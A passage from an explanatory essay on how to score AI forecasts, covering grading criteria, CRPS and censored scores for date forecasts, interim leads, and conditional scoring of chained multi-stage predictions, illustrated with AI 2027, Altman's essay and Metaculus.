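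2. Write the criteria before looking at the outcomes. For Amodei's prediction this means choosing whose code counts, how to measure it and which records to trust. Some outcomes are too famous for a grader not to know them. In those cases someone unfamiliar with the result can write the criteria, or the grader can list every reasonable reading and grade each one.

3. Decide how to treat vague probabilities. A grader might translate "plausible" as anything from 20% to 80% and report the score at both ends. Statements that something "may" happen stay on the list as ungradable, because their number shows how much of a person's record is open to testing.

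4. Give the predictions to at least two graders who have no stake in the result and who work separately, without seeing the forecaster's name where that is possible. The forecaster can supply evidence and explain what they meant, but should not have a vote. AI models can help with the search for evidence. Two models may share the same blind spots, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

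5. Publish the first verdicts along with the final ones. Simple agreement between graders can mislead, because two people who each mark half of the predictions as hits at random will agree half the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could have remained. If graders agree on 80% of predictions and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Where they cannot settle a disagreement, the score should be a range covering both verdicts. Graders who drop such predictions should say how many they dropped and what the score would have been with them included.

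## How is a forecast of a date scored before and after the date has passed?

Many people forecast AI by naming the year when a milestone will arrive. A forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2029 could mean at least three things. 2029 may be the year the forecaster thinks is most likely (the mode), the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to arrive (the median), or the average of all the dates they consider possible, weighted by probability (the mean).

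The mode, median and mean of a date forecast can be far apart, because a milestone can arrive decades later than expected but can't arrive before today. Suppose someone gives a 35% chance to 2029, 25% to 2031, 20% to 2036 and 20% to 2061. Their mode is 2029, their median is 2031 and their mean is 2037, and they could truthfully give any of these as their forecast. If they also see some chance that the milestone will never arrive, they have no mean date.

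Newspapers have confused the mode (the most likely year) with the median when reporting on AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by a member of the team, the scenario centred on 2027 because Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, still considered that the most likely year. His median had already moved to 2028, and by January 2026 it was December 2030. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, the Washington Post and others had compared the old mode with new figures based on medians. If 2028 means the middle of 2028, Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years. Starting from 2027 makes the change look a year larger.

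### The arrival curve and the CRPS

A full forecast avoids the confusion by giving the probability that the milestone will arrive by each date. Plotted on a chart, these probabilities form a curve that starts near zero and never falls. The median is the date when the curve crosses 50%, and the most likely year is the one in which it rises most. The curve can stay below 100%, which leaves some probability that the milestone never arrives.

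Each point on the curve is a yes-or-no forecast with its own deadline, and therefore has its own Brier score. The CRPS adds these up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − o(s))² ds

Here F(s) is the stated probability that the milestone arrives by date s, and o(s) is 0 for dates before it arrives and 1 from then on. The integral adds up the squared gaps between F(s) and o(s) over all dates. With only a few deadlines, a grader can add up the Brier scores at those points, which gives a coarser version called the ranked probability score.

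The CRPS of a date forecast is in units of time, and zero is perfect. Suppose a milestone arrives at the start of 2029. A forecaster who was certain of the start of 2027 has a Brier score of 1 for every deadline in the two years between, so their CRPS is two years. Another forecaster gave a 50% chance to the start of 2027 and 50% to the start of 2031. Their cumulative probability stays at 50% for the four years between those dates, with a Brier score of 0.25 throughout, so their CRPS is one year.

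An equivalent formula takes the average distance between the forecast dates and the actual date, then subtracts half the average distance between two dates drawn independently from the forecast. For the second forecaster, both averages are two years, so the score is 2 − ½ × 2 = 1 year.

### Scoring only up to today

Computing the full CRPS requires the actual date. If the event has not happened by the time of scoring, the scorer knows only that its date is later, and statisticians call the event censored. Medical researchers often face this problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive.

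A forecast of when an AI milestone will arrive can be scored by adding up the Brier scores only for deadlines up to the grading date. Each of these deadlines has a known outcome, whether or not the milestone has arrived. Because each Brier score is proper, forecasters cannot improve their expected total by misreporting their probability for any of these deadlines.

In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) state the general principle that the grader should censor the forecast in the same way as the outcome. The grader merges all dates after the grading date into a single outcome, "not yet", and then applies a proper score. Under the log score, if the milestone has not arrived, the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to "not yet". If it has arrived, their score is the logarithm of the steepness of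 their cumulative probability curve at the arrival date, which is the probability per unit of time.

The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, describes a similar method for questions about dates and quantities. Each question has a fixed range. If the outcome falls outside it, Metaculus scores the forecast like a yes-or-no forecast, using the probability that the forecaster placed there. Inside the range, a very narrow forecast can earn a log score above zero, so Metaculus limits how narrow a forecast can be.

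This kind of score doesn't depend on what a forecaster said about dates after today. Two forecasters whose curves agree until today and differ after that get the same score. Jonkers and colleagues give the example of a study that follows patients for two years, which cannot test a five-year probability without extrapolation.

The grading date must also be fixed in advance, so that it doesn't depend on how events unfold. A critic who grades a forecast the day after a famous deadline passes, or an admirer who grades it the day after a breakthrough, biases the result by the choice of date.

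Graders must also stop at the grading date for milestones that have arrived. A grader working at the end of 2027 should ignore what forecasters said about 2028, even for a milestone that arrived in 2026. *Countdown Regression*, a 2018 paper on medical forecasting, broke this rule by proposing the survival-CRPS, a score that stops at the grading date if the event has not happened but covers all later dates if it has. Forecasters can exploit the difference by raising their curve to 100% from the grading date onward. If the event has happened, they are not penalized for the later dates. If it has not, the score does not cover the dates they raised. *Countdown Regression* described the score as proper, but *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) showed that it is not.

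Scoring is also complicated in medical studies because patients can drop out at different times. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) found that common scores for such data can become improper when a study ends early or some patients never have the event. In those cases, a version of the Brier score favours forecasts that put the event too early. Graders of AI forecasts can avoid this by fixing one grading date for everyone.

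### Five forecasters and a factory

In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) tested several scores in a simulation where they knew which forecaster should score best. The simulation had 10,000 factory products. Each product's time to failure was the sum of three random parts, which averaged three months, two months and one month.

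Lucy knows only how lifetimes vary in general. Muli also knows the first part of each product's lifetime, and Hannah knows the first two. All three make the best forecasts they can with what they know. Penny and Omar know as much as Hannah but misjudge the third part. Penny expects it to be half as long as it really is on average, and Omar expects it to be three times as long. A sound score should therefore rank Hannah first and Muli ahead of Lucy.

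| Scoring method | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny (too early) | Omar (too late) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all failure dates known | 1.374 | 0.949 | 0.495 | 0.576 | 1.001 |
| Log score, all failure dates known | 2.275 | 1.858 | 0.992 | 1.290 | 1.429 |
| Linear score (improper) | −0.122 | −0.186 | −0.502 | −0.670 | −0.251 |
| CRPS, only products that failed within 4 months (improper) | 1.749 | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |
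| Survival-CRPS at 2 months (improper) | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| CRPS up to 6 months | 0.627 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| CRPS up to 12 months | 1.339 | 0.920 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 |
| Log score up to 6 months | 1.475 | 1.140 | 0.546 | 0.711 | 0.786 |
| Log score up to 12 months | 2.243 | 1.827 | 0.969 | 1.260 | 1.397 |

Lower is better in every row, because Taggart and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the log score. Penny, who predicts failure too early, scores best under all three improper methods. The linear score favors her because it rewards forecasters for concentrating probability on the dates they think most likely. Hannah scores best under all the proper scores, including those that stop after 6 or 12 months, which Taggart and colleagues call "threshold-weighted" and prove to be proper.

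However, even under a proper score, the order of the other forecasters can change with the cut-off. Under the CRPS, Omar beats Muli when scoring stops at 6 months but loses when it stops at 12. Omar's extra knowledge helps him with early deadlines, and his exaggerated waiting times hurt him later. Under the log score, Omar beats Muli at both cut-offs. Anyone comparing two flawed forecasters should therefore report which cut-off and score they used, and ideally try more than one of each.

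Taggart and colleagues also applied the truncated CRPS to real flood forecasts for an Australian river system. Forecasters issued predictions on 665 occasions, and on more than 81% of them the water did not reach the minor flood level within the seven days covered. The score still distinguished between two forecasting systems, whose average scores were 3.3 and 3.7 hours. That comparison drew on hundreds of similar cases, which a grader of AI forecasts rarely has.

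### Medians can be scored, but means cannot

Forecasters who give a single date can still be scored if the date is a median. The grader first replaces any forecast date later than the grading date with the grading date, even if the milestone has already arrived. The error is the gap between the resulting date and the date the milestone arrived, or the grading date if it has not arrived. Suppose a milestone has not arrived by the end of 2026, and three forecasters gave medians of the end of 2025, 2030 and 2045. The first has an error of one year so far. The other two have no error yet, so their scores are the same.

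The same approach works for other quantiles, such as the date by which a forecaster gives a 90% chance of arrival, although the formula then penalizes early and late errors differently. It also works for a range between two quantiles. But scoring late quantiles provides little information until their dates are near. In the factory simulation with a six-month cut-off, Lucy's and Muli's 90% dates both fell beyond the cut-off for about 97% of products. Taggart and colleagues could not establish that Muli was better with 10,000 products and needed 500,000.

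A mean date cannot be validly scored before the outcome is known. The forecaster who gave a 20% chance to 2061 had a mean of 2037. Suppose a second forecaster agrees with the first, except that she gives that last 20% to 2101, so her mean is 2045. Their curves are identical until 2061, so a grader working in 2050 has no evidence to favour either one. Yet a score that rewards honesty would have to reward the first for saying 2037 and the second for saying 2045. Taggart and colleagues prove from cases like this that no scoring rule can do both.

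Even when every date is known, the score has to match the kind of date forecasters state. Squared error rewards them for stating their mean, and absolute error rewards them for stating their median. When Taggart and colleagues scored mean dates by absolute error, Penny beat Hannah by 0.706 to 0.729. With medians, Hannah won by 0.686 to 0.754. They also note that no score makes the mode the best answer. A grader can count whether the named calendar year was right, but that gives no credit for being close. So it makes sense to ask forecasters for a median or, better, the whole probability curve.

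### An interim lead can disappear

In January 2025, two forecasters, A and B, each predict when a milestone will arrive. It has not arrived by the end of 2026, but it arrives in 2027.

| Deadline | A's probability | B's probability | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 (not reached) | 20% | 5% | 0.0400 | 0.0025 |
| End of 2026 (not reached) | 45% | 12% | 0.2025 | 0.0144 |
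| **Total after two years** | | | **0.243** | **0.017** |
| End of 2027 (reached) | 65% | 22% | 0.1225 | 0.6084 |
| **Total after three years** | | | **0.365** | **0.625** |

After two years, A's total is 14 times as large as B's. A year later, after the milestone has arrived in 2027, A is ahead. If the milestone had not arrived that year either, the totals would have been 0.665 for A and 0.065 for B.

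The interim result was valid, but it was always going to favour B. Until a milestone arrives, whoever gave it the lowest probabilities has the best score, and someone who said "never" has a perfect one. Under a proper score, forecasters can expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they believe, but the better forecaster won't necessarily lead on one unfinished question.

The log score gives a better idea of how strong the evidence is. A gave a 55% chance that the milestone would not arrive by the end of 2026, and B gave 88%, so the actual outcome was 1.6 times as likely under B's forecast. A reader who initially trusted the two curves equally should now give B's a 62% chance of being the better one, a modest lead. If the milestone arrives in 2027, A will take the lead, because A gave that year 20% and B gave it 10%.

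Dismissing the interim score would also be a mistake. Once the first two years have passed without an arrival, A's own curve implies only a 36% chance of one in 2027 (20% divided by the remaining 55%). So even A should then expect B to be ahead at the end of 2027. An interim verdict is most useful if it gives both totals and lists the outcomes that would reverse their order.

Forecasters often postpone their dates while they wait, and they can do so without changing their minds, though critics tend to read the delay as an admission of error. For example, a forecaster who gives each of the next ten years an equal chance has a median five years away. If two years pass without the milestone, the eight remaining years are still equally likely, and the median is now six years after the original forecast, a year later than before.

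### Scoring only the milestones already reached

Graders often wait for a milestone to arrive and then check what people had predicted. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, but here the cases graded depend on how much time has passed, because at first only the milestones that came early have known dates.

Suppose there are 100 milestones, and each is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years. A well-calibrated forecaster says so. A hasty forecaster says that every milestone will arrive within two years, with a 50% chance in each year. After two years, 20 have arrived, ten in each year. The table adds up each forecaster's average Brier scores for the one-year and two-year deadlines.

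| Milestones graded | Calibrated forecaster | Hasty forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 already reached | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| All 100 | 0.25 | 1.05 |

The two totals happen to swap exactly. The calibrated forecaster had predicted that 20 milestones would arrive by the time of grading, and 20 did. All 20 arrived well before that forecaster's median of five years, so a grader who looked only at these would wrongly conclude that AI was moving much faster than expected.

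Yes-or-no questions with distant deadlines cause the same trouble. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no. They found questions like this, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, in sets of past questions used to test AI forecasting systems. At least 3.8% of the questions in one set, and at least 10% in another, were there only because the event had happened early. A system that knows roughly when the test takes place can answer these without skill at forecasting.

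Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which a grader could already confirm any possible answer. That means setting aside the Sudan question until 2036, even though its answer is known, because keeping it would count early successes before failures could be confirmed. Arrival curves waste less data, since the grader can use the part of every curve up to the grading date, even for milestones that have not arrived.

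### Many deadlines, one date

The outcomes at a curve's yearly deadlines depend on one another, so they are not separate tests. If a milestone has not arrived by the end of 2026, it cannot have arrived by the end of 2025. If it arrives in 2027, the outcome for every later deadline is "yes". With monthly deadlines, B would have 24 forecasts on the right side of 50% by the end of 2026, all because the milestone had not yet arrived. Monthly deadlines would also inflate the sum of Brier scores. If B's curve rises evenly within each year, the monthly total by the end of 2026 is about 0.11, more than six times the yearly total of 0.017. The CRPS prevents this inflation by weighting each Brier score by the length of time it covers.

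Log scores need more care, because adding them across overlapping deadlines counts the same period twice. If a grader adds A's log scores for "not by the end of 2025" (80%) and "not by the end of 2026" (55%), the result is the logarithm of 0.80 × 0.55 = 44%. But A gave a 55% chance to both being true, because the second can be true only if the first is.

The solution is to ask for each year's probability on the assumption that the milestone has not arrived before that year. A gave 2025 a 20% chance. A's curve puts another 25% on 2026, which is about 31% of the remaining 80%. The chance of getting through both years without the milestone is then 0.80 × 0.69 = 55%, which matches A's original curve, and the log scores add up correctly.

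This corrects the total but doesn't add evidence about the forecaster's skill. A shortage of computing power, or any other cause of delay, may well hold up a milestone in one year and again in the next, and different milestones can be late for the same reason. A calibration chart built from ten yearly deadlines for each of six milestones would show 60 forecasts, but they concern at most six arrival dates.

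## How is a chained prediction with several dated stages scored?

A chained prediction is a forecast of several dated stages in which each later stage depends on earlier ones. OpenAI's two targets form a short chain, because a company that can't build a research intern is unlikely to build a full researcher. Other predictions look like chains, but their stages don't depend on each other. For example, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that 2025 "has seen" the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work, that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world.

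A grader should score each item separately, because Altman did not say that the robots depend on the insights. The first is barely a forecast, since he was describing agents that already existed. The second, about insights, came true on most readings, because AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics by August 2026. The third, about robots, cannot be graded as worded. *Thanks For the Memos*, a reply to Altman, called the prediction bold except for the "may" and the open meaning of phrases such as "tasks in the real world".

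Separate probabilities for the items on a list don't determine how likely the whole list is. Suppose Altman had given the insights 80% and the robots 50%. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 40%. It could be as high as 50% if they tend to arrive together, or as low as 30% if progress on one takes money and talent from the other.

The same essay also contains a real chain. Altman imagines that companies make the first million humanoid robots by conventional methods. Those robots then run the whole supply chain and build more robots, which build chip factories and data centres. Each stage depends on the one before it, but Altman gave no dates.

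### The chain rule

Suppose two forecasters put dates on a version of this chain. In stage 1, a million humanoid robots are at work by the end of 2028. In stage 2, robots run an entire robot factory by the end of 2030. In stage 3, robots build a chip factory by the end of 2032. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume for now that a stage can happen only if the previous one met its deadline.

The joint probability is the chance that all three stages happen as stated. The chain rule gives it as the product of each stage's probability given the earlier ones:

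P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2)

This rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, since multiplying P(2 | 1) by P(1) gives P(1 and 2). Multiplying that by P(3 | 1 and 2) adds the third stage. The rule is exact however strongly the stages depend on each other, but people often misjudge the probabilities they put into it.

Forecaster 1 gives the three stages 60%, 70% and 50%, so the joint probability is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21%. Forecaster 2 gives them 30%, 90% and 90%, for a joint probability of 24.3%. These totals are close, but the forecasters disagree about where the chain is likely to fail. Forecaster 2 thinks the first million robots are the hard part and the rest will follow easily, while Forecaster 1 sees a serious risk of failure at every stage.

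The chain can break at any of the three stages or hold to the end, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Forecaster 1's probability | Forecaster 2's probability | Forecaster 1's log score | Forecaster 2's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 fails | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.92 | −0.36 |
| Stage 1 happens, stage 2 fails | 0.18 | 0.03 | −1.71 | −3.51 |
| Only stage 3 fails | 0.21 | 0.027 | −1.56 | −3.61 |
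| All three happen | 0.21 | 0.243 | −1.56 | −1.41 |

If stage 1 fails, Forecaster 2 has the better score, but nobody has learned whether 90% was reasonable for the later stages, because they were never tested. If only stage 3 fails, Forecaster 2 gets a large penalty for having been so sure of it, while Forecaster 1 had given that outcome nearly eight times as much probability. If all three stages happen, Forecaster 2 wins narrowly, because confidence in the last two stages more than makes up for doubt about the first.

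### Adding up the stages

A grader can also get these log scores by scoring each stage separately and adding the results. When only stage 3 fails, Forecaster 2 scores −1.20 for the first stage, −0.11 for the second and −2.30 for the third, for a total of −3.61. This works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Greenberg made this point about independent events, but it also holds for events that depend on each other if the grader uses conditional probabilities.

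Scoring each stage separately also shows which stage a model predicted poorly. Wilkerson and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs*, did this with a New Zealand study that followed children for five years. Their model predicted each family's social background, economic status and number of stressful events, and whether a child went to hospital. They compared the log penalty at each stage with the penalty the model implied. For stressful events the penalty was 2.95 standard deviations too high, well above the 1.96 they treat as suspicious, while the other three stages were within the normal range. The fit was particularly poor for families with low social and economic status.

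That check needs many families passing through the same steps. An AI chain happens only once, so a bad score at one stage shows where this forecast went wrong but can't show that the forecaster's reasoning about that stage was generally poor.

Brier scores don't add up in this way, so scoring each stage separately can rank forecasters differently from scoring the whole chain as one event. If all three stages happen, Forecaster 1's Brier scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.25, for a total of 0.50. If the grader instead treats the chain as one event with a probability of 21%, the Brier score is 0.79², or 0.62.

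| Scoring method when all three stages happen | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier scores of the three stages, added | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Brier score of the whole chain as one event | 0.62 | 0.57 | 2 |
| Squared errors over all four outcomes, added | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1 |
| Log score, by stages or as a whole | −1.56 | −1.41 | 2 |

Smith and Bickel (2020) show in *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces* that this is a general problem. Under some common scoring rules, the ranking of forecasters depends on whether the grader scores a sequence of forecasts piece by piece or as a joint forecast. They describe "additive" rules, under which the score for the joint forecast equals the sum of the scores for its parts, and prove that only the log score meets the strongest version of this requirement. The log score is therefore the best main score for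 a chain. A grader who also reports Brier scores should decide beforehand how to divide the chain.

The grader has to record which stage failed, because even the log score can mislead if the grader records only that the chain failed. Forecaster 1 gave a 79% chance that some stage would fail, and Forecaster 2 gave 75.7%. Scored only on the chain's failure, Forecaster 1 does better (−0.24 against −0.28) whichever stage fails, including stage 1, where Forecaster 2's forecast was clearly better.

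Averaging causes a different problem. Suppose a chain has two stages, and the grader divides the total Brier score by the number of stages tested. If the first stage fails, its full penalty counts. If it succeeds, the grader also tests the second stage, which halves the first stage's penalty. A forecaster who believes the first stage is 60% likely then gets the best expected score by forecasting 43%. Adding the scores, or always dividing by the same number, removes this incentive to understate the probability.

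### One error charged three times

Many forecasters give each stage a cumulative probability, which is the chance that the chain gets at least that far. Forecaster 1's cumulative probabilities are 60%, 42% and 21%. If stage 1 fails, none of the three events happens, and the Brier scores are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.04. They add up to 0.58, although only stage 1 went wrong. When the grader scores the links instead, that failure adds 0.36.

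The total of 0.58 still comes from a proper rule, so forecasters have no reason to lie. But it gives the first stage extra weight and makes one miss look like three. Longer chains make this worse. Suppose a forecaster gives the first of ten stages 60% and considers the other nine certain to follow. All ten cumulative probabilities are 60%, so if the first stage fails, the total penalty is 3.6. Critics could list ten failed predictions, though the forecaster made only one uncertain judgment. If the first stage succeeds and the others follow, admirers could just as misleadingly list ten correct predictions.

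As with overlapping yearly deadlines, the solution is to score conditional probabilities. When each stage requires the one before, the conditional probability is 70% for stage 2 (42% divided by 60%) and 50% for stage 3 (21% divided by 42%). The grader can then score each stage whose outcome is known, leaving out any whose preceding stage didn't happen.

### When an earlier stage fails

Forecaster 1's 70% for stage 2 was conditional on stage 1 succeeding. Once stage 1 has failed, the usual practice is to void that forecast, so that it neither raises nor lowers the forecaster's score. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes how the platform does this. For each pair, forecasters give two probabilities for a "child" question, one if the "parent" question resolves yes and one if it resolves no. When the parent resolves, Metaculus cancels the forecast for the case that didn't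 occur and scores the other like any yes-or-no forecast.

One early pair of questions asked whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the search market, and whether it would if Bing didn't. Users gave the fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't. Metaculus considered the case where Bing falls short but Alphabet's value drops below $1 trillion anyway. The 44% forecast then gets a Brier score of 0.31, and the 56% forecast isn't scored because its condition wasn't met.

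Metaculus calls a forecast voided in this way "annulled", and uses "ambiguous" for questions where nobody can establish what happened. Both can happen in a chain. If robot makers kept their sales secret, stage 1 might be ambiguous, and the grader wouldn't know which forecast for stage 2 to score.

Voiding doesn't recreate the forecaster's dilemma, even though the grader scores some forecasts and drops others. The grader selects forecasts by whether the condition written into the question was met, regardless of how the later stage turned out. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting a link, because their forecast doesn't affect whether the link counts.

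However, a forecaster who gives stage 1 a 1% chance may have little reason to take care over stage 2, because they expect the grader to void it 99 times out of 100. Later stages also produce little evidence. If Forecaster 2 made 100 similar forecasts and was perfectly calibrated, the grader would score stage 2 in 30 of them and stage 3 in 27.

Scoring is also harder when the forecaster can influence the condition. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes between rewarding accuracy about the results of the action people take and rewarding accuracy about what the other actions would have led to. Under its definitions, a conditional scoring rule must do both to be proper. Suppose a robot maker predicts that its machines will run a factory within two years of the millionth sale, and then cancels production. The company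 has voided its own prediction, so a grader who scores only what happened can't test it.

Conditional bets work similarly and show another advantage of the log score. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market in which anyone may replace the current probabilities with their own. Each person receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. Someone who knows about factories but not about robot sales can bet only on stage 2 given stage 1, and neither wins nor loses if stage 1 fails.

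Hanson proved that only a logarithmic rule guarantees that a bet on stage 2, conditional on stage 1, leaves the probability of stage 1 unchanged. Suppose the market gives stage 1 a 60% chance and stage 2 a 50% chance if stage 1 happens, and the factory expert raises the second figure to 90%. Stage 1 stays at 60% under the log rule but drops to about 54% under a market version of the Brier score, although the expert expressed no view about it. The log rule therefore lets specialists bet on different links without changing each other's estimates.

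### Late, out of order or by another route

Events may not follow the order and timing that a chain assumes. Suppose stage 1 predicts that a million robots will be at work by the end of 2028, but the millionth starts in March 2029. Robots then run a factory in 2030, as stage 2 predicted. A grader who counts stage 1 as correct is changing the forecast, because the deadline was missed. But if the grader voids stage 2 because stage 1 was three months late, the forecaster gets no credit for being right about the factory.

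The forecaster can prevent this by giving stage 2 a second probability for the case where stage 1 misses its deadline. Forecaster 1 might say 70% if stage 1 is on time and 20% if it isn't. If stage 1 is late, the grader scores that miss and uses the 20% to score stage 2, for a log score of −0.92 − 1.61 = −2.53. This method still treats a three-month delay the same as a ten-year delay, so forecasts of arrival dates work better.

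Stages can also happen in the wrong order. If robots run a factory in 2027 and the millionth humanoid starts work in 2028, both stages meet their deadlines. The forecast as worded is right so far, even though the forecaster was wrong to think the factory needed a million humanoids first. A grader should report the order separately, because a reader may rely on the causal explanation as well as the dates.

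The chain rule works in any order. For the commuter in the earlier example, the chance of a wet day with a late train is 15% whether the calculation starts with the rain (0.30 × 0.50) or the train (0.20 × 0.75). Problems arise only when a forecaster has left out some combination of events or called it impossible. For example, a forecaster who gives stage 2 no chance of happening without stage 1 gets a log score of minus infinity if it does.

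Reaching a later stage by another route is a real possibility here. Harms (2025), in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, doubts that humanoids will be the most common robots and suggests smaller bodies with long arms, or four-legged machines with wheels for feet. Such machines could run a factory long before anyone has built a million humanoids. Forecaster 1's total probability for stage 2 has to include this:

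0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50

The 42% is the chance that stage 1 meets its deadline and stage 2 follows, and the 50% is the chance of reaching stage 2 whether or not stage 1 meets its deadline. Someone deciding whether to retrain factory workers needs the 50%. If robots run a factory by 2030 without the million humanoids, the chain has failed but the prediction about factories has come true, and a fair grader reports both results. The grader can score the 50% even if the outcome of stage 1 is ambiguous.

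### Fixed deadlines or gaps?

When each stage has a fixed deadline, a delay in an early stage can make every later stage late. A reader of Harms's essay complained that a single event arriving a few months early would throw off the whole AI 2027 timeline. Harms agreed that the timeline would not withstand unexpected breakthroughs or setbacks, but still thought it was worthwhile as a best guess.

The alternative is to score the gaps between the arrivals of consecutive stages. Suppose a forecaster predicts stage 1 for December 2028 and stage 2 for December 2030, a gap of 24 months. The table gives the total error under each method for two possible outcomes.

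| Stage 1 arrives | Stage 2 arrives | Error in the two dates | Error in the first date and the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2029 | March 2031 | 3 + 3 = 6 months | 3 + 0 = 3 months |
| December 2029 | December 2030 | 12 + 0 = 12 months | 12 + 12 = 24 months |

In the first case, the forecaster correctly predicted that the factory would come two years after the millionth robot, so gap scoring counts the initial delay only once. In the second case, the factory arrived when the forecaster expected, but gap scoring penalizes the forecaster because the factory followed stage 1 sooner than predicted.

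Whether it is fairer to score the gaps between stages or their calendar dates depends on the forecaster's claim. If engineers can't start on the factory until they have learned from a million working robots, the forecaster is really predicting the gap. The calendar date is the real prediction when a company has already scheduled the factory to open in 2030 and the robots are only one of its inputs. Forecasters should say which they mean. Gap scores should also appear alongside the actual dates, since a forecaster can get every later gap right in a chain that starts ten years late. A pace multiplier measures how fast a whole scenario is unfolding compared with its predicted speed.

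A grader can't work out a forecaster's median gap between two milestones by subtracting one median date from the other. A comment on Harms's essay makes this point about two AI 2027 milestones, an AI that programs better than any human and one that beats top experts at nearly everything. Medians of 2029 for the first and 2031 for the second would not imply a median gap of two years. For example, a forecaster might consider three futures equally likely, with the two milestones arriving in 2027 and 2031 in the first, 2029 and 2030 in the second, and 2031 and 2032 in the third. The medians are 2029 and 2031, but the gaps are four years, one year and one year, so the median gap is one year. Forecasters therefore have to state the gap separately from the dates.

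Gaps between stages can be censored too. If stage 1 arrives in mid-2030 and grading takes place at the end of that year, the grader can see the gap to stage 2 only if it is shorter than six months. Averaging only the completed gaps would make progress look faster than it was. The grader can adapt the truncated CRPS that Taggart and colleagues tested by scoring the forecast for the gap only up to the grading date, whether or not stage 2 has arrived.

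Metaculus has a question format suited to forecasting the gap between two stages. Forecasters give two probability distributions for a later quantity, which could be the number of months between the stages. One distribution applies if an earlier event happens, and the other applies if it doesn't. However, the earlier event must be a yes-or-no question, so a forecaster who expects the gap to depend on when stage 1 arrives needs several such questions.

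### The full joint distribution

The most complete forecast of a chain gives a probability to every combination of arrival dates. For Forecaster 1's first two stages, a coarse version might look like this.

| | Stage 2 by end of 2030 | Stage 2 in 2031 or 2032 | Stage 2 later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1 by end of 2028** | 42% | 10% | 8% |
| **Stage 1 in 2029 or 2030** | 6% | 10% | 4% |
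| **Stage 1 later or never** | 2% | 4% | 14% |

The top row adds up to Forecaster 1's 60% for stage 1, and the left column adds up to the 50% for stage 2, regardless of when stage 1 happens. A late stage 1 no longer voids any part of the forecast. If the millionth robot starts work in March 2029 and robots run a factory in 2031, the forecaster gets the natural logarithm of 10%, or −2.30. Scoring the two stages in turn gives the same total. Two forecasters who use the same table can compare their scores directly, but narrower bands would lower everyone's scores.

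The table also allows an interim score. Suppose stage 1 arrived in 2029 and stage 2 has not arrived by the end of 2030. The grader doesn't yet know which of the last two columns is right, so the forecaster gets the logarithm of 10% + 4%, which is −1.97. The final score will be lower than this, because whichever of the two boxes turns out to be right had a smaller probability than both together.

Tables like this grow quickly. Ten stages with five date bands each would need almost ten million boxes. A forecaster can instead publish, say, 10,000 simulated futures, each listing a date for every stage. A grader can then count how many have stage 1 on time, and how many of those also have stage 2 on time. The grader should choose fairly broad date bands beforehand, since the exact combination of ten dates that occurs may not appear in any of the futures, which would make the log score minus infinity.

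Forecasters can also state fewer probabilities if they specify which stages have no direct bearing on each other. Three yes-or-no stages with every combination allowed need seven probabilities: one for stage 1, two for stage 2 and four for stage 3. If stage 3 depends only on whether stage 2 happened on time, five are enough. For ten stages, the number falls from 1,023 to 19 if each stage depends only on the one before it. Hanson notes that people often struggle to state probabilities but can quickly and confidently identify events that aren't directly related.

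### Why write an unlikely scenario?

A scenario describes only one of many possible paths, often in great detail, so the probability that all of it comes true is tiny. A story with 20 details, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about a 1% chance of being entirely right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he and his co-authors had tried to make AI 2027 as plausible as they could at its level of detail. For example, they had to name specific goals for the story's AI systems, and he recalled giving the goals they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

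Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a typical future either. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. An author who always picks the more likely option will write a story with no such event, even though the chance of at least one over three years is 67%. Lifland thought that AI 2027 probably contained too few surprises, but he recognised that critics would call any particular surprise far-fetched.

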